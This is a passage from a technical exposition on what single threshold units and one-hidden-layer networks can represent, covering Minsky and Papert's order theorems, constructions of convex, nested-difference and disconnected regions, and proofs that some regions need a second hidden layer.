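The same features cannot represent the ring 1 ≤ x² + y² ≤ 4, even with xy added. Along the horizontal axis the output has to change four times, at −2, −1, 1 and 2. But along any straight line the weighted sum is a polynomial of degree at most 2 in the position, so it changes sign at most twice. Features up to degree 4 are enough, because with s = x² + y² the condition −s² + 5s − 4 ≥ 0 holds exactly when s is between 1 and 4. In general, if the output has to change more than k times along some line, features up to degree k are not enough.

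For XOR, the missing feature is the product x₁x₂. The unit

x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0

has sum 0.5 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and −0.5 at (0, 0) and (1, 1). With the product as a third coordinate, the four inputs become (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). These are the corners of a tetrahedron, so one unit can now produce all 16 labellings of them.

Squares add nothing when the inputs are 0 or 1, because x² = x. But one unit given all the products of distinct inputs can compute every Boolean function. Minsky and Papert (1967) proved this in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* by constructing a term for each input combination that should give 1. The term multiplies xᵢ for every bit that is 1 and 1 − xᵢ for every bit that is 0, so it equals 1 at that combination and 0 at all the others. Adding these terms and expanding the brackets gives a weighted sum of products. For XOR, x₁(1 − x₂) +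 (1 − x₁)x₂ becomes x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. There are 2ⁿ − 1 products for n inputs, which is more than a million for 20 inputs.

### Minsky and Papert's perceptron

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) used the word "perceptron" for a unit with features, though it now often means a single unit on raw inputs. Their perceptron classifies a figure on a grid of squares, called the retina, where each square is an input with the value 1 if it is black. The features are a fixed set of predicates, which are functions with the value 0 or 1, and one threshold unit takes their weighted sum.

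If the predicates were unrestricted, one threshold unit could compute any function, because one of the predicates could be that function. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert mainly limit how many inputs each predicate can depend on. The order of a function is the smallest k for which one threshold unit can compute it from any number of predicates that each depend on at most k inputs.

Any predicate that depends on k inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of those inputs, which is a polynomial of degree at most k. The order of a function is therefore the lowest degree of a polynomial that is at least 0 where the function is 1 and negative where it is 0.

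AND and OR have order 1 for any number of inputs, and XOR has order 2. "Exactly M of the n inputs are 1", with M strictly between 0 and n, also has order 2. If s is the number of 1s, the condition −(s − M)² ≥ 0 holds only when s = M, and expanding s² gives only single inputs and products of pairs.

Convexity has order at most 3. For every three squares p, q and r with q on the segment between p and r, let a predicate be 1 when p and r are black and q is white. The figure is convex if all these predicates are 0, so the unit can recognize convex figures with weight −1 on each predicate and bias 0.

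### Parity

Parity of n inputs has order n, the highest possible, so at least one feature must depend on all n inputs. The proof shows that if a weighted sum of products of at most k inputs computes parity, then k is at least n.

- Reordering the inputs does not change how many of them are 1, so the sum with its inputs reordered also computes parity. The average of these sums over all n! orders computes parity too, because an average of numbers that are all at least 0 is at least 0, and an average of negative numbers is negative.
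- In the averaged sum, all products of j inputs have the same weight βⱼ. If s inputs are 1, exactly C(s, j) of those products equal 1. The averaged sum is therefore P(s) = β₀ + β₁C(s, 1) + … + βₖC(s, k), where β₀ is the bias. Since C(s, j) is a polynomial of degree j in s, P has degree at most k.
- P is negative at s = 0, at least 0 at s = 1, negative at s = 2, and so on up to s = n. Adding a small enough constant makes it strictly positive at every odd s and leaves it negative at every even s. It then has a root in each of the n gaps between consecutive whole numbers. A nonzero polynomial of degree at most k has at most k roots, so k ≥ n.

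Averaging the raw inputs that have s ones gives the point (s/n, …, s/n), and these points lie on a straight line with alternating labels. *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (2022) gives the general rule that a data set containing all the symmetric copies of each of its points, with the same label, is linearly separable exactly when the averages of those copies are linearly separable.

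A unit with all the products does compute parity. For three inputs it is

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃ − 0.5 ≥ 0,

and for more inputs the weights continue as −8, 16 and so on. No product can be left out. If the product of some group of inputs were missing, setting all the other inputs to 0 would leave a unit that computes the parity of that group from smaller products, which the proof rules out.

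The weights also have to be large. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) restates the book's bound for a unit whose weighted sum, before the bias, is at least 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1 and at most 0 otherwise. The product of all n inputs then needs a weight of at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ in magnitude, which is its size in the pattern above. For 20 inputs that is 524,288.

### Connectedness

A figure is connected if a path of black squares, each sharing an edge with the next, leads from any black square to any other. Minsky and Papert proved that the order of this property increases without limit as the grid grows.

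Their proof uses a grid with 2m + 1 rows of 4m² squares in which every odd-numbered row is black. The figure is connected exactly when each of the m even-numbered rows contains at least one black square. Suppose one unit can recognize connectedness using features that each depend on at most k squares. Shuffling the squares within an even row does not affect connectedness, so averaging the unit's weighted sum minus its threshold over all such shuffles gives a polynomial Q(s₁, …, s_m) of degree at most k, where sᵢ is the number of black squares in the i-th even row. Q is at least 0 when every sᵢ is at least 1, and negative when any of them is 0.

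Setting sᵢ = (t − (2i − 1))² for every i makes Q a polynomial in t of degree at most 2k. The largest count needed is (2m − 1)², which fits in a row of 4m² squares. At t = 1, 3, …, 2m − 1 one of the rows is empty, so Q is negative. At t = 0, 2, …, 2m every row has at least one black square, so Q is at least 0. Q therefore changes sign 2m times, which requires 2k ≥ 2m, or k ≥ m. The number of squares in the grid is proportional to m³, so the order grows at least as fast as the cube root of that number.

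The failure also occurs in a smaller case, with seven rows of four squares, the odd rows again black, and features that depend on at most two squares. One figure has 4, 1 and 1 black squares in its three even rows, and another has 3, 3 and 0. In each figure, the six black squares in the even rows form six pairs within a row and nine pairs across rows. The averaged sum is therefore the same for both, but only the first figure is connected.

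In a note added to the 1967 paper before it went to print, Minsky and Papert raised the bound from the cube root to the square root of the number of squares. On a grid whose opposite edges join up, the order is larger still. Minsky and Papert state that on such a grid of 100 × 100 squares, some features must depend on many hundreds of squares each. These results describe how the order grows with the size of the grid, and as Wang (2000) points out, they do not rule out a solution for a grid of fixed size.

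If each feature can depend only on squares within a fixed distance of each other, there is a much shorter proof that one unit cannot tell whether a figure is connected. The proof uses figures made of three parallel bars, longer than that distance, with one link at each end that joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. The figure is connected if the links go to different bars, but if they go to the same bar, the third bar is separate. No feature covers both ends, so the weighted sum is a part that depends on the left link, plus a part that depends on the right link, plus a constant. The unit would have to compute the XOR of the two links from this sum, which is impossible for the same reason that a single unit cannot compute the XOR of two inputs.

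One unit can still test whether a figure is connected, using only products of up to four inputs, if the figure is nonempty and certain to have no holes. The unit counts the black squares, subtracts the number of pairs of black squares that share an edge, and adds the number of all-black 2 × 2 blocks. The result is the Euler number, which equals the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. Without holes, the figure is connected exactly when the Euler number is 1, so the unit checks that the number is at most 1.5. The test can fail if holes are allowed, because a ring beside a separate dot also has Euler number 2 − 1 = 1. Doroudi notes in *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities* that this positive result at first surprised Minsky and Papert.

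### What the book proved and how people read it

The perceptrons defined in *Perceptrons* can compute XOR with a single feature that depends on two inputs. People often remember the book for showing that a perceptron cannot compute XOR, which is true of a unit that receives only the raw inputs.

The theorems about order apply to any network with one hidden layer in which each hidden unit depends on few inputs, whether or not training adjusts those units. They do not apply to hidden threshold units that take every input, and the 1967 paper gives a network that computes the parity of n bits with about n such units. They also do not apply to deeper networks. A chain of small XOR networks, each combining the parity so far with the next bit, computes the parity of any number of bits, although each unit has only a few inputs.

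Minsky and Papert had only conjectures about hidden threshold units that take every input. They expected connectedness to require a number of hidden units approaching the number of closed curves that fit on the grid, and they wrote that their methods did not carry over to such machines. Their 1969 book also gives an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", referring to the extension to many layers, and describes explaining or rejecting that judgment as an important research problem (quoted on Quotewise, a quotation site). O'Toole (2026), in *(Multilayer Perceptrons) Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, calls it the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. The success of trained multilayer networks has since shown that the judgment was wrong, but it was a guess about research prospects and none of the theorems depended on it.

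Minsky and Papert published an expanded edition in 1988, after neural networks had become popular again. According to Liu, they added a prologue and an epilogue because they felt readers had missed the book's lesson.

In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert replied separately to the charge that the book had tried to kill the field. He admitted "some hostility in the energy behind the research" and said the research was partly meant to stop money and effort going into misleading applications. But he also wrote that more than half of the book was about surprising things perceptrons can do, and blamed its reception on a habit in AI of judging whole kinds of machine at once. In his account, he and Minsky had asked what networks are good for, task by task. The theorems support this account, since they sort tasks by order, with convexity near the bottom and parity at the top, but in the remark about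 sterility he and Minsky did judge a whole kind of machine.

### When features are the better choice

Fixed features work well when someone already knows which ones the task needs. A disc around the origin, for example, needs only x² and y². Minsky and Papert made the same point about learning, citing Arthur Samuel's checkers program as a case where the features suited the task. Badly chosen features can have the same values at points with different labels, and then no unit can separate those points. For example, x² and y² have the same values at (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

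If the right features are unknown, the obvious fallback is to include every product up to some degree k. Their number grows roughly as nᵏ/k!. Cover gives the exact count, including the constant, as C(n + k, k) when inputs may repeat within a product. For n = 100, the unit needs this many weights, counting the bias:

| Highest degree k | Inputs that are 0 or 1 | Inputs that take any value |
|---|---|---|
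| 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 2 | 5,051 | 5,151 |
| 3 | 166,751 | 176,851 |
| 4 | 4,087,976 | 4,598,126 |

With 100 inputs, products of input pairs are manageable, but products of triples require a great deal of data and storage. Using pairs gives one unit 5,151 weights, enough to fit every possible labelling of 5,000 points in general position. A perfect fit to that many such points is therefore no evidence that the features suit the task.

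Features that work for two tasks separately may also fail when the tasks are combined. If the inputs are divided into three equal groups A, B and C, "more 1s in A than in C" has order 1, and so does "more 1s in B than in C". Minsky and Papert showed that the order of "both are true" grows without limit as the groups grow. *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons* (Bruce and Easdown, 2009) amended their proof. A network with one hidden layer can do the combined task with two hidden units that make the comparisons and an output unit that computes AND.

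## Building regions with one hidden layer

A threshold network with one hidden layer can represent any convex polyhedral region. Such a region is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, one for each flat side. Each hidden unit tests one inequality, and the output unit computes AND, so the network outputs 1 where all the inequalities hold.

### One unit for each side

Suppose the region has m sides. For each one, take a hidden unit that outputs 1 on the boundary hyperplane and on the half of the space that contains the region. Inside the region all m units output 1, so their outputs add up to m. Outside it at least one unit outputs 0, so the total is at most m − 1. The output unit is

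u₁ + u₂ + … + u_m − m ≥ 0.

A bias of −(m − 0.5) gives the same region and keeps the sum at least 0.5 away from zero for every input, so small rounding errors don't change the result.

For a triangle, the hidden weights can be computed from the corners. The hidden unit for the side through corners p and q has weights (p₂ − q₂, q₁ − p₁) and the bias that makes its sum zero at p. If its sum at the third corner is negative, the signs of its weights and bias have to be reversed.

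For the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (1, 3), the side through (4, 0) and (1, 3) gives a unit with weights (−3, −3) and bias 12. The sum at the third corner, (0, 0), is 12, which is positive, so the signs are right, and dividing by 3 gives 4 − x − y ≥ 0. The side through (0, 0) and (1, 3) gives −3x + y, which is −12 at (4, 0), so flipping the signs gives 3x − y ≥ 0. The bottom side gives y ≥ 0.

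| Point | y | 4 − x − y | 3x − y | Units that output 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), inside | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| (2, 2), on the sloping right side | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| (3, 2), outside | 2 | −1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, −1), outside | −1 | 6 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

The region this network represents includes all three of its sides. A network that leaves out the right side replaces that side's unit with the reversed unit v, which outputs 1 where x + y − 4 ≥ 0 and has output weight −1. The output unit then outputs 1 where u₁ + u₃ − v − 2 ≥ 0, with u₁ and u₃ testing y ≥ 0 and 3x − y ≥ 0. Aarts and colleagues use this method to represent any finite intersection of half-spaces exactly, regardless of which sides it includes.

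The construction works in any dimension and for bounded or unbounded regions. A cube in n dimensions takes 2n hidden units, and a quadrant of the plane takes two.

### XOR and other finite sets of points

A strip between two parallel lines is a convex region with two sides, and it can separate the two XOR classes. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) have x₁ + x₂ = 1, while the other two points have sums of 0 and 2. Let hidden unit u output 1 where x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0, and let hidden unit v output 1 where x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 ≥ 0. The output unit then outputs 1 where u − v − 0.5 ≥ 0, which is the strip 0.5 ≤ x₁ + x₂ < 1.5.

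| Input | u | v | u − v − 0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The hidden layer maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same point, so the four inputs land on three corners of a square, and a line separates the corner those two share from the other two corners. The decision region is the strip where x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.5 and below 1.5.

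More parallel lines extend this to any finite set of labelled points in which no point has two different labels. Choose a direction w in which no two points have the same value of w·x. Such a direction always exists, because two points have the same value only if w lies in the hyperplane of directions perpendicular to the segment between them, and finitely many hyperplanes cannot fill the space. Sort the points by w·x and put a hyperplane perpendicular to w between neighbours wherever the label changes. Each hidden unit tests whether x is past one of these hyperplanes. The output weights alternate between 1 and −1, so the weighted sum switches between two values exactly where the label changes. For M points this takes at most M − 1 hidden units. Huang and Lippmann trace the proof to a 1965 book by Nils Nilsson.

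Parity of three bits works the same way. The hidden units u₁, u₂ and u₃ test whether the number of 1s is at least 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 respectively, and the output unit is 1 when u₁ − u₂ + u₃ − 0.5 ≥ 0.

Classifying a finite data set therefore never requires a second hidden layer. The network may still classify new points poorly, because the stripes between the hyperplanes are oriented by the arbitrary direction w rather than by any pattern in the data.

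### Regions in several pieces

The output unit can do more than AND. Consider two separate squares, both with y between 0 and 1, one with x between 0 and 1 and the other with x between 2 and 3. Six side lines bound them, giving the conditions

x ≥ 0, x ≤ 1, x ≥ 2, x ≤ 3, y ≥ 0, y ≤ 1.

No point meets all six conditions, because x cannot be both at most 1 and at least 2. A point in either square meets three of the four conditions on x and both conditions on y, for a total of five. A point between the squares, or to the left or right of both, meets only two of the conditions on x, and a point above or below them meets only one of the conditions on y. The total outside the squares is at most four, so the output unit u₁ + … + u₆ − 5 ≥ 0 gives exactly the two squares.

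As x increases, the number of conditions it meets goes 2, 3, 2, 3, 2. Subtracting 2 gives a function that is 1 when x is within the range of either square and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting 1 from the number of conditions y meets gives a function that is 1 for y between 0 and 1 and 0 elsewhere. The sum of the two functions is 2 in the squares and at most 1 elsewhere, so any threshold between 1 and 2, such as 1.5, separates the squares from the rest of the plane.

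As with a linear output, crossing a hidden unit's line changes the output unit's sum by the same amount everywhere along the line, but the output changes only if the sum crosses the threshold. For example, crossing x = 1 from left to right lowers the sum from 5 to 4 at y = 0.5, which crosses the threshold, and from 4 to 3 at y = 2, which does not.

The same kind of network can represent a grid of separate squares. Defining k intervals in x takes 2k conditions. A point meets k + 1 of them if it is inside an interval and k if it is outside. A grid of 10 by 10 separate squares takes 20 units for x and 20 for y, with an output threshold of 22, so 40 hidden units form 100 disconnected pieces.

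### How the convex rule fell

Several researchers published counterexamples to the convex rule between 1987 and 1989. Alexis Wieland and Russell Leighton gave a C-shaped region, which is connected but not convex. Reed and Marks (1999) reproduce the network in their textbook chapter *MLP Representational Capabilities*. The network has ten hidden units, each connected to only one of the two inputs with weight 1 or −1, and an output threshold of 8.7.

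Huang and Lippmann credited Wieland and Leighton and added a hand-built network whose region has two separate pieces, along with ten more complicated regions. They thought the examples suggested that one hidden layer could form regions of any shape, but they knew of no general proof. None exists, because no network with one hidden layer can form certain regions with flat sides.

Others still thought that one hidden layer could form only convex regions or connected non-convex ones. In 1989 Makhoul and two colleagues explained how it can also form disconnected regions, and derived an expression for the number of cells that make up the decision regions, to help choose the number of hidden units. Makhoul, El-Jaroudi and Schwartz (1991) presented the argument in a journal article, *Partitioning capabilities of two-layer neural networks*.

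Huang and Lippmann also found that such regions are hard to learn. Because each line affects a whole half-plane, a small error in the slopes of two lines in their example might slightly enlarge one piece and remove the other. They trained smooth versions of the units by backpropagation, which adjusts all the weights step by step to reduce the output error. The network needed over 300,000 trials to separate the two pieces.

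Networks with one and two hidden layers did not differ significantly in error or training time on nine test regions, and both took more than 100,000 trials on complex regions. These experiments used the training methods and computers of 1987, so they are weak evidence about training today.

### Cutting a hole

The square ring that remains when [1, 2]² is removed from [0, 3]² has a hole, so it is not convex. Let Σa be the number of conditions that a point meets among 0 ≤ x, x ≤ 3, 0 ≤ y and y ≤ 3, and let Σb be the number it meets among 1 ≤ x, x ≤ 2, 1 ≤ y and y ≤ 2. A network with these eight hidden units and the output unit

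4Σa − Σb − 13 ≥ 0

represents the ring exactly.

| Position | Point | Σa | Σb | 4Σa − Σb − 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of the ring | (0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Left arm of the ring | (0.5, 1.5) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Hole | (1.5, 1.5) | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Left of the ring | (−1, 1.5) | 3 | 3 | −4 |
| Beyond a corner | (−1, −1) | 2 | 2 | −7 |

Inside the large square, 4Σa is 16, so the sum is negative only if all four inner conditions hold. Outside the large square, 4Σa is at most 12, so the sum is negative whatever Σb is. Reed and Marks draw a "square donut" that also uses eight hidden units.

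The same idea gives a C-shaped region if a notch replaces the hole. Cutting the points with x ≥ 1 and 1 ≤ y ≤ 2 out of the square [0, 3]² uses three inner conditions in addition to the square's four, so the network needs seven hidden units. The output unit is 1 when 3Σa − Σb − 10 ≥ 0.

### Nested differences

The ring is a convex region minus a convex region. The construction can continue by putting a smaller convex piece back into the hole, cutting a hole in that piece, and so on. Aarts and colleagues proved that one hidden layer can represent every region of the form

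V₁ \ (V₂ \ (V₃ \ …)),

where each V is a finite intersection of half-spaces and the backslash means "without". Shonkwiler proved the same for what he called convex recursive deletion regions. These start from a nest of convex regions C₁ ⊃ C₂ ⊃ C₃ ⊃ … and consist of C₁ without C₂, together with C₃ without C₄, and so on. Mayoraz, in *On the Complexity of the Class of Regions*, reports that the two groups reached the condition independently.

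The proof by Aarts and colleagues adds one convex region at a time, starting from the innermost. Suppose a network with one hidden layer already represents a region Q. Write its output condition as g ≥ 0, where g takes only whole-number values between −α and β, with α at least 1. Let P be a convex region with k sides, and let s be the number of its side conditions that a point meets. Then the condition

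α(s − k) − g − 1 ≥ 0

represents P without Q, using only the hidden units of P and Q.

- At a point in P, s = k and the condition becomes g ≤ −1. Since g is a whole number, this holds exactly when the point is outside Q.
- At a point outside P, s is at most k − 1, so the first term is at most −α. Since −g is at most α, the whole sum is at most −1.

For the ring, Q is the small square, g = Σb − 4, and α = 4. The formula gives 4(Σa − 4) − (Σb − 4) − 1, which is the output unit above.

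The new sum lies between −(kα + β + 1) and α − 1, so the next convex region out needs the weight kα + β + 1. Around the ring this is 4·4 + 0 + 1 = 17. If Σc counts the conditions met for the square [−1, 4]², then

17Σc − 4Σa + Σb − 56 ≥ 0

gives that square without the ring, which is an outer frame plus the central square. The weights for further squares are 72, 305 and 1,292, and the tenth square in the nest has weight 416,020. In general the weights grow roughly as the product of the numbers of sides. The number of hidden units grows only as their sum, and a line that belongs to several of the convex regions needs only one unit.

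*A study on the partitioning capabilities of two-layer neural networks* (Lin and El-Jaroudi, 1994) showed that networks with one hidden layer can form four, five and six nested regions. The theorem covers any depth of nesting when the regions are convex with flat sides.

### Choosing smaller weights

Shonkwiler's proof works on the corners of the cube that represent the cells. A point is classified by checking the side conditions from the outermost convex region inwards and stopping at the first one it fails. The output is 0 if that condition belongs to C₁, 1 if it belongs to C₂, 0 if it belongs to C₃, and so on. Every point that fails the first condition therefore gets the output 0, so all the corners on one face of the cube have the same label, apart from corners that no input produces.

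Shonkwiler's main lemma is that if a hyperplane separates the two labels on one face of a cube, and every corner on the opposite face has the same label, then some hyperplane separates the labels on the whole cube. A large enough weight on the digit that distinguishes the two faces gives such a hyperplane. Repeating this step for each condition gives the whole network.

The lemma also explains why the collection of nested-difference regions contains the complement of each of its regions and the intersection of each with any convex polyhedral region. Shonkwiler showed that this is the smallest collection that contains the convex polyhedral regions and has both properties.

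In *A Constructive algorithm to solve “convex recursive deletion” (CoRD) classification problems*, Cabrelli, Molter and Shonkwiler use the lemma to construct the output weights. Each hidden unit now outputs 1 when its condition fails, which happens on the outer side of its line.

1. Start with a constant of 1 if the innermost convex region should give 1, and −1 if it should give 0.
2. Go through the convex regions from the innermost outwards. A side's weight is positive if the points just beyond it should give 1, and negative if they should give 0.
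3. The size of the weight is the total size of all earlier weights with the opposite sign, leaving out the constant. Add 2 if the new weight and the constant have opposite signs.

A cruder version gives successive sides weights of size 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, so that each is larger in size than all the earlier ones combined.

Their worked example starts with the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), removes the unit square, and puts back the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If t, q and r are the numbers of failed conditions for the small triangle, the square and the large triangle, the recipe gives

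1 − 2t + 6q − 26r ≥ 0.

The point (0.25, 0.25) satisfies every condition, so its sum is 1. The point (0.8, 0.8) is in the removed part. It fails only the condition for the sloping side of the small triangle, so its sum is −1. At (2, 1.5) the sum is 1 − 2 + 12 = 11, and at (5, 0.5), which is outside all the shapes, it is 1 − 2 + 6 − 26 = −21. The ten sides lie on six lines, so six hidden units are enough.

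As Cabrelli and colleagues point out, the same region can have more than one nest. The region here is also the large triangle without the triangle with corners (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). If v counts the failed conditions for that smaller triangle, the output unit's condition is −1 + 2v − 6r ≥ 0, and the largest weight falls from 26 to 6. It is therefore worth looking for a shallow nest before computing weights.

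For the square ring, the recipe gives −1 + 2(4 − Σb) − 8(4 − Σa) ≥ 0, which simplifies to 4Σa − Σb − 12.5 ≥ 0. The weights match those from the earlier proof, but the threshold is now halfway between the closest values of 4Σa − Σb for the two labels. Cabrelli and colleagues show that their choice puts the output unit's hyperplane as far as possible from the nearest corners. But they count corners that no input produces, and ignoring those can allow a wider gap. In the ring, no point can fail both x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 2, so the output unit 2Σa − Σb − 4.5 ≥ 0 also works. Its hyperplane is about 0.11 from the nearest corner that an input produces, compared with 0.06 for the recipe.

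For nested rectangles with parallel sides, the weights need not multiply at all. Number the rectangles from the inside, and let vᵢ be the number of side conditions of the i-th rectangle that a point fails. If the innermost rectangle should give 0, the output unit

v₁ − 2v₂ + 3v₃ − 4v₄ + … − 1 ≥ 0

is correct for any number of rectangles. A point fails at most two conditions of any rectangle, and if it fails one for an outer rectangle it fails the matching one for every inner rectangle. Read from the inside out, the numbers vᵢ are therefore some 2s, then some 1s, then 0s.

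Let S_j = 1 − 2 + 3 − … ± j, which is (j + 1)/2 for odd j and −j/2 for even j. If the point is outside j rectangles and fails two conditions for l of them, the alternating sum is S_j + S_l. This sum is at least (j + 1)/2 − (j − 1)/2 = 1 for odd j and at most −j/2 + j/2 = 0 for even j, as required. With ten nested squares, the largest weight is 10 instead of 416,020.

### Finding the nest

A region does not always come with its nest marked, but Aarts and colleagues give an algorithm that finds one.

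1. Let T be the region.
2. Take the convex hull of T, including its boundary.
3. Replace T by the part of that hull that is not in T.
4. Stop if T is empty. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The hulls, in order of appearance, are V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on. For the ring, the first hull is [0, 3]², and removing the ring from it leaves the hole. The hull of the hole is the hole itself, so nothing remains and the algorithm stops after two hulls. An example region from Makhoul's 1989 paper takes nine hulls, all rectangles.

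If a region is a nested difference of k convex regions, each including its boundary, the algorithm stops after at most k hulls, so it finds the shallowest nest of this kind. If two successive hulls are equal, every later hull equals them too, so the algorithm never stops and the region has no such nest. Aarts and colleagues conjectured that the algorithm can fail to stop only in this way, but had only a sketch of a proof.

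The shallowest nest does not always use the fewest lines. For example, the L-shape left when [1, 2]² is removed from [0, 2]² has a pentagonal hull with a sloping side from (2, 1) to (1, 2), and the part of the hull outside the L is a triangle. The pentagon and triangle together use seven lines, including x + y = 3, which is not a side of the L. Describing the L as the square minus the points with x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1 takes only six lines. The output unit is then 2Σa − Σb − 7 ≥ 0, where the a are the outputs of the four units for the square and the b are those of the units for x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1. Mayoraz reports a proof, found with Motakuri Ramana, that every nested-difference region has a nest that uses only the lines needed to describe the region itself.

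Boundaries can also make the algorithm stall on a region that a network with one hidden layer can represent. If the ring includes the edge of its square hole, the first step leaves the hole without its edge. The second hull adds the edge, so the next remainder is the edge alone. Its hull is the same square as the previous hull, so the algorithm stalls. Two closed squares side by side cause the same stall. If the network needs to be correct only almost everywhere, discarding any remainder that has no area solves the problem.

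Aarts and colleagues note that the time needed to compute the hulls grows exponentially with the dimension, which limits the method to small problems. Mayoraz showed that deciding whether a region is a nested difference is NP-hard in general, so no known method is efficient in every case. For a fixed number of inputs, the time needed to decide this grows only polynomially with the length of the region's description.

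If the algorithm does not stop, this suggests, but does not prove, that one hidden layer is too few. Aarts and colleagues tried it on the dynamic lot-sizing problem, which asks how much to produce in each period to meet demand at the lowest cost. They had believed for some time that the problem's decision regions were nested differences, but the algorithm did not stop. Closer study showed that no network with one hidden layer could represent those regions. For some other regions on which the algorithm does not stop, one hidden layer is enough.

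### Extra lines in place of a layer

The algorithm never stops on the union of the squares [0, 1]² and [3, 4]². The hull of the union is a hexagon. The part of the hexagon between the squares has a rectangular hull, with corners (1, 0), (4, 3), (3, 4) and (0, 1). Removing that part from the rectangle leaves two triangles, one in each square. The hull of the triangles is the same rectangle, so the algorithm repeats the same steps forever. The triangles have area, so the boundary is not the cause this time.

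Nor can a network do the job with hidden units only on the eight side lines. All these lines are vertical or horizontal, so the output unit's sum has the form G(x) + H(y), where the bias is included in G. The network would have to satisfy four inequalities:

| Point | Required output | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | G(0.5) + H(0.5) ≥ 0 |
| (3.5, 3.5) | 1 | G(3.5) + H(3.5) ≥ 0 |
| (0.5, 3.5) | 0 | G(0.5) + H(3.5) < 0 |
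| (3.5, 0.5) | 0 | G(3.5) + H(0.5) < 0 |

Adding the first two inequalities gives a total of at least zero, but adding the last two makes the same total negative. This contradiction has the same form as the one for XOR, and it remains no matter how many vertical and horizontal lines the network has.

Two sloping lines remove it. The strip |x − y| ≤ 1.5 contains both squares, where x and y differ by at most 1. It misses the squares [0, 1] × [3, 4] and [3, 4] × [0, 1], where they differ by at least 2. The two extra units test x − y + 1.5 ≥ 0 and y − x + 1.5 ≥ 0, which makes ten hidden units with the eight for the side lines. A point in either diagonal square meets three of the four conditions on x, three of the four on y, and both conditions for the strip, which makes eight. The output unit is therefore

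u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁₀ − 8 ≥ 0.

| Point | Conditions on x | Conditions on y | Strip | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| (3.5, 3.5) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| (0.5, 3.5) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| (0.5, 2) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

A point outside both squares meets at least one fewer condition in x, in y or for the strip than a point inside a square does, so its total is at most seven. The network therefore represents the two squares exactly, including their boundaries.

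With unequal weights, a single sloping line is enough. Let p be the unit for x − y + 1.5 ≥ 0, and write [x ≥ 0] for the output of the unit that tests x ≥ 0, and likewise for the others. The output unit

2[x ≥ 0] + 2[x ≤ 1] + [x ≥ 3] + [x ≤ 4] + [y ≥ 0] + [y ≤ 1] + 2[y ≥ 3] + 2[y ≤ 4] + 2p − 11 ≥ 0

gives the two squares with nine hidden units. The sum is exactly 0 in both squares and −1 or less everywhere else.

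The sloping lines help because each extra unit adds a digit to the codes. This moves the cells to the corners of a larger cube, where a hyperplane can separate them. Adding the product x₁x₂ as a fixed feature makes XOR separable in the same way. The sloping lines are not sides of the region, and crossing them does not change the output. A network with two hidden layers would not need them, because it could test for each square separately.

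Brightwell and colleagues credit Michel Cosnard, Pascal Koiran and Hélène Paugam-Moisy with showing in 1993 that extra hyperplanes can remove the need for a second hidden layer. They also restate a theorem by Gavin Gibson that guarantees suitable extra lines for a region in the plane if the network has to be correct only within a bounded part of the plane, no three side lines meet at a point, and no side line has the region on its left in one place and on its right in another. The diagonal squares meet these conditions, but the squares [0, 1]² and [1, 2]², which touch at a corner, violate the last one.

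Gibson's proof does not show how to find the extra lines, and a region may need many of them. Mayoraz notes that for some simple regions in the plane, the only known networks with one hidden layer have a number of hidden units that grows exponentially with the length of the region's description.

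## Telling when one hidden layer cannot do it

One hidden layer can represent two diagonally separated squares if it uses extra lines, but no number of extra lines is enough when the squares touch at a corner, as [0, 1]² and [1, 2]² do. The reason is easiest to see with a pair of opposite quadrants of the plane, a simpler region because its sides lie on only two lines.

### Two opposite quadrants

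The region xy ≥ 0 consists of the first and third quadrants and both axes. Suppose some network with one hidden layer of any size represents it. Let S(x, y) be the output unit's weighted sum, including its bias. Then S is at least 0 in the region and negative outside it.

There are finitely many hidden lines, and each one other than x = 0 meets x = 0 in at most one point, so we can choose a height h > 0 such that none of these other lines passes through (0, h) or (0, −h). Near these two points, only the hidden units whose boundary is x = 0 can change their output. For small ε, moving from (−ε, h) to (ε, h) therefore changes S by an amount D that depends only on those units' output weights, and moving from (−ε, −h) to (ε, −h) changes S by the same D.

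| Crossing x = 0 from left to right | Left of the line | Right of the line | Sign of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| At height h | outside, S < 0 | in the region, S ≥ 0 | positive |
| At height −h | in the region, S ≥ 0 | outside, S < 0 | negative |

D cannot be both, so no such network exists. The proof uses only points off the hidden units' lines, so it also rules out networks that are correct almost everywhere. Adding hidden units can shrink the area where the network is wrong, but never to zero. A network with a second hidden layer can represent the region.

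For the squares that touch at (1, 1), the same proof works with the line x = 1. At height 0.5 the region is on the left of this line, and at height 1.5 it is on the right.

### Why XOR on four points is easier

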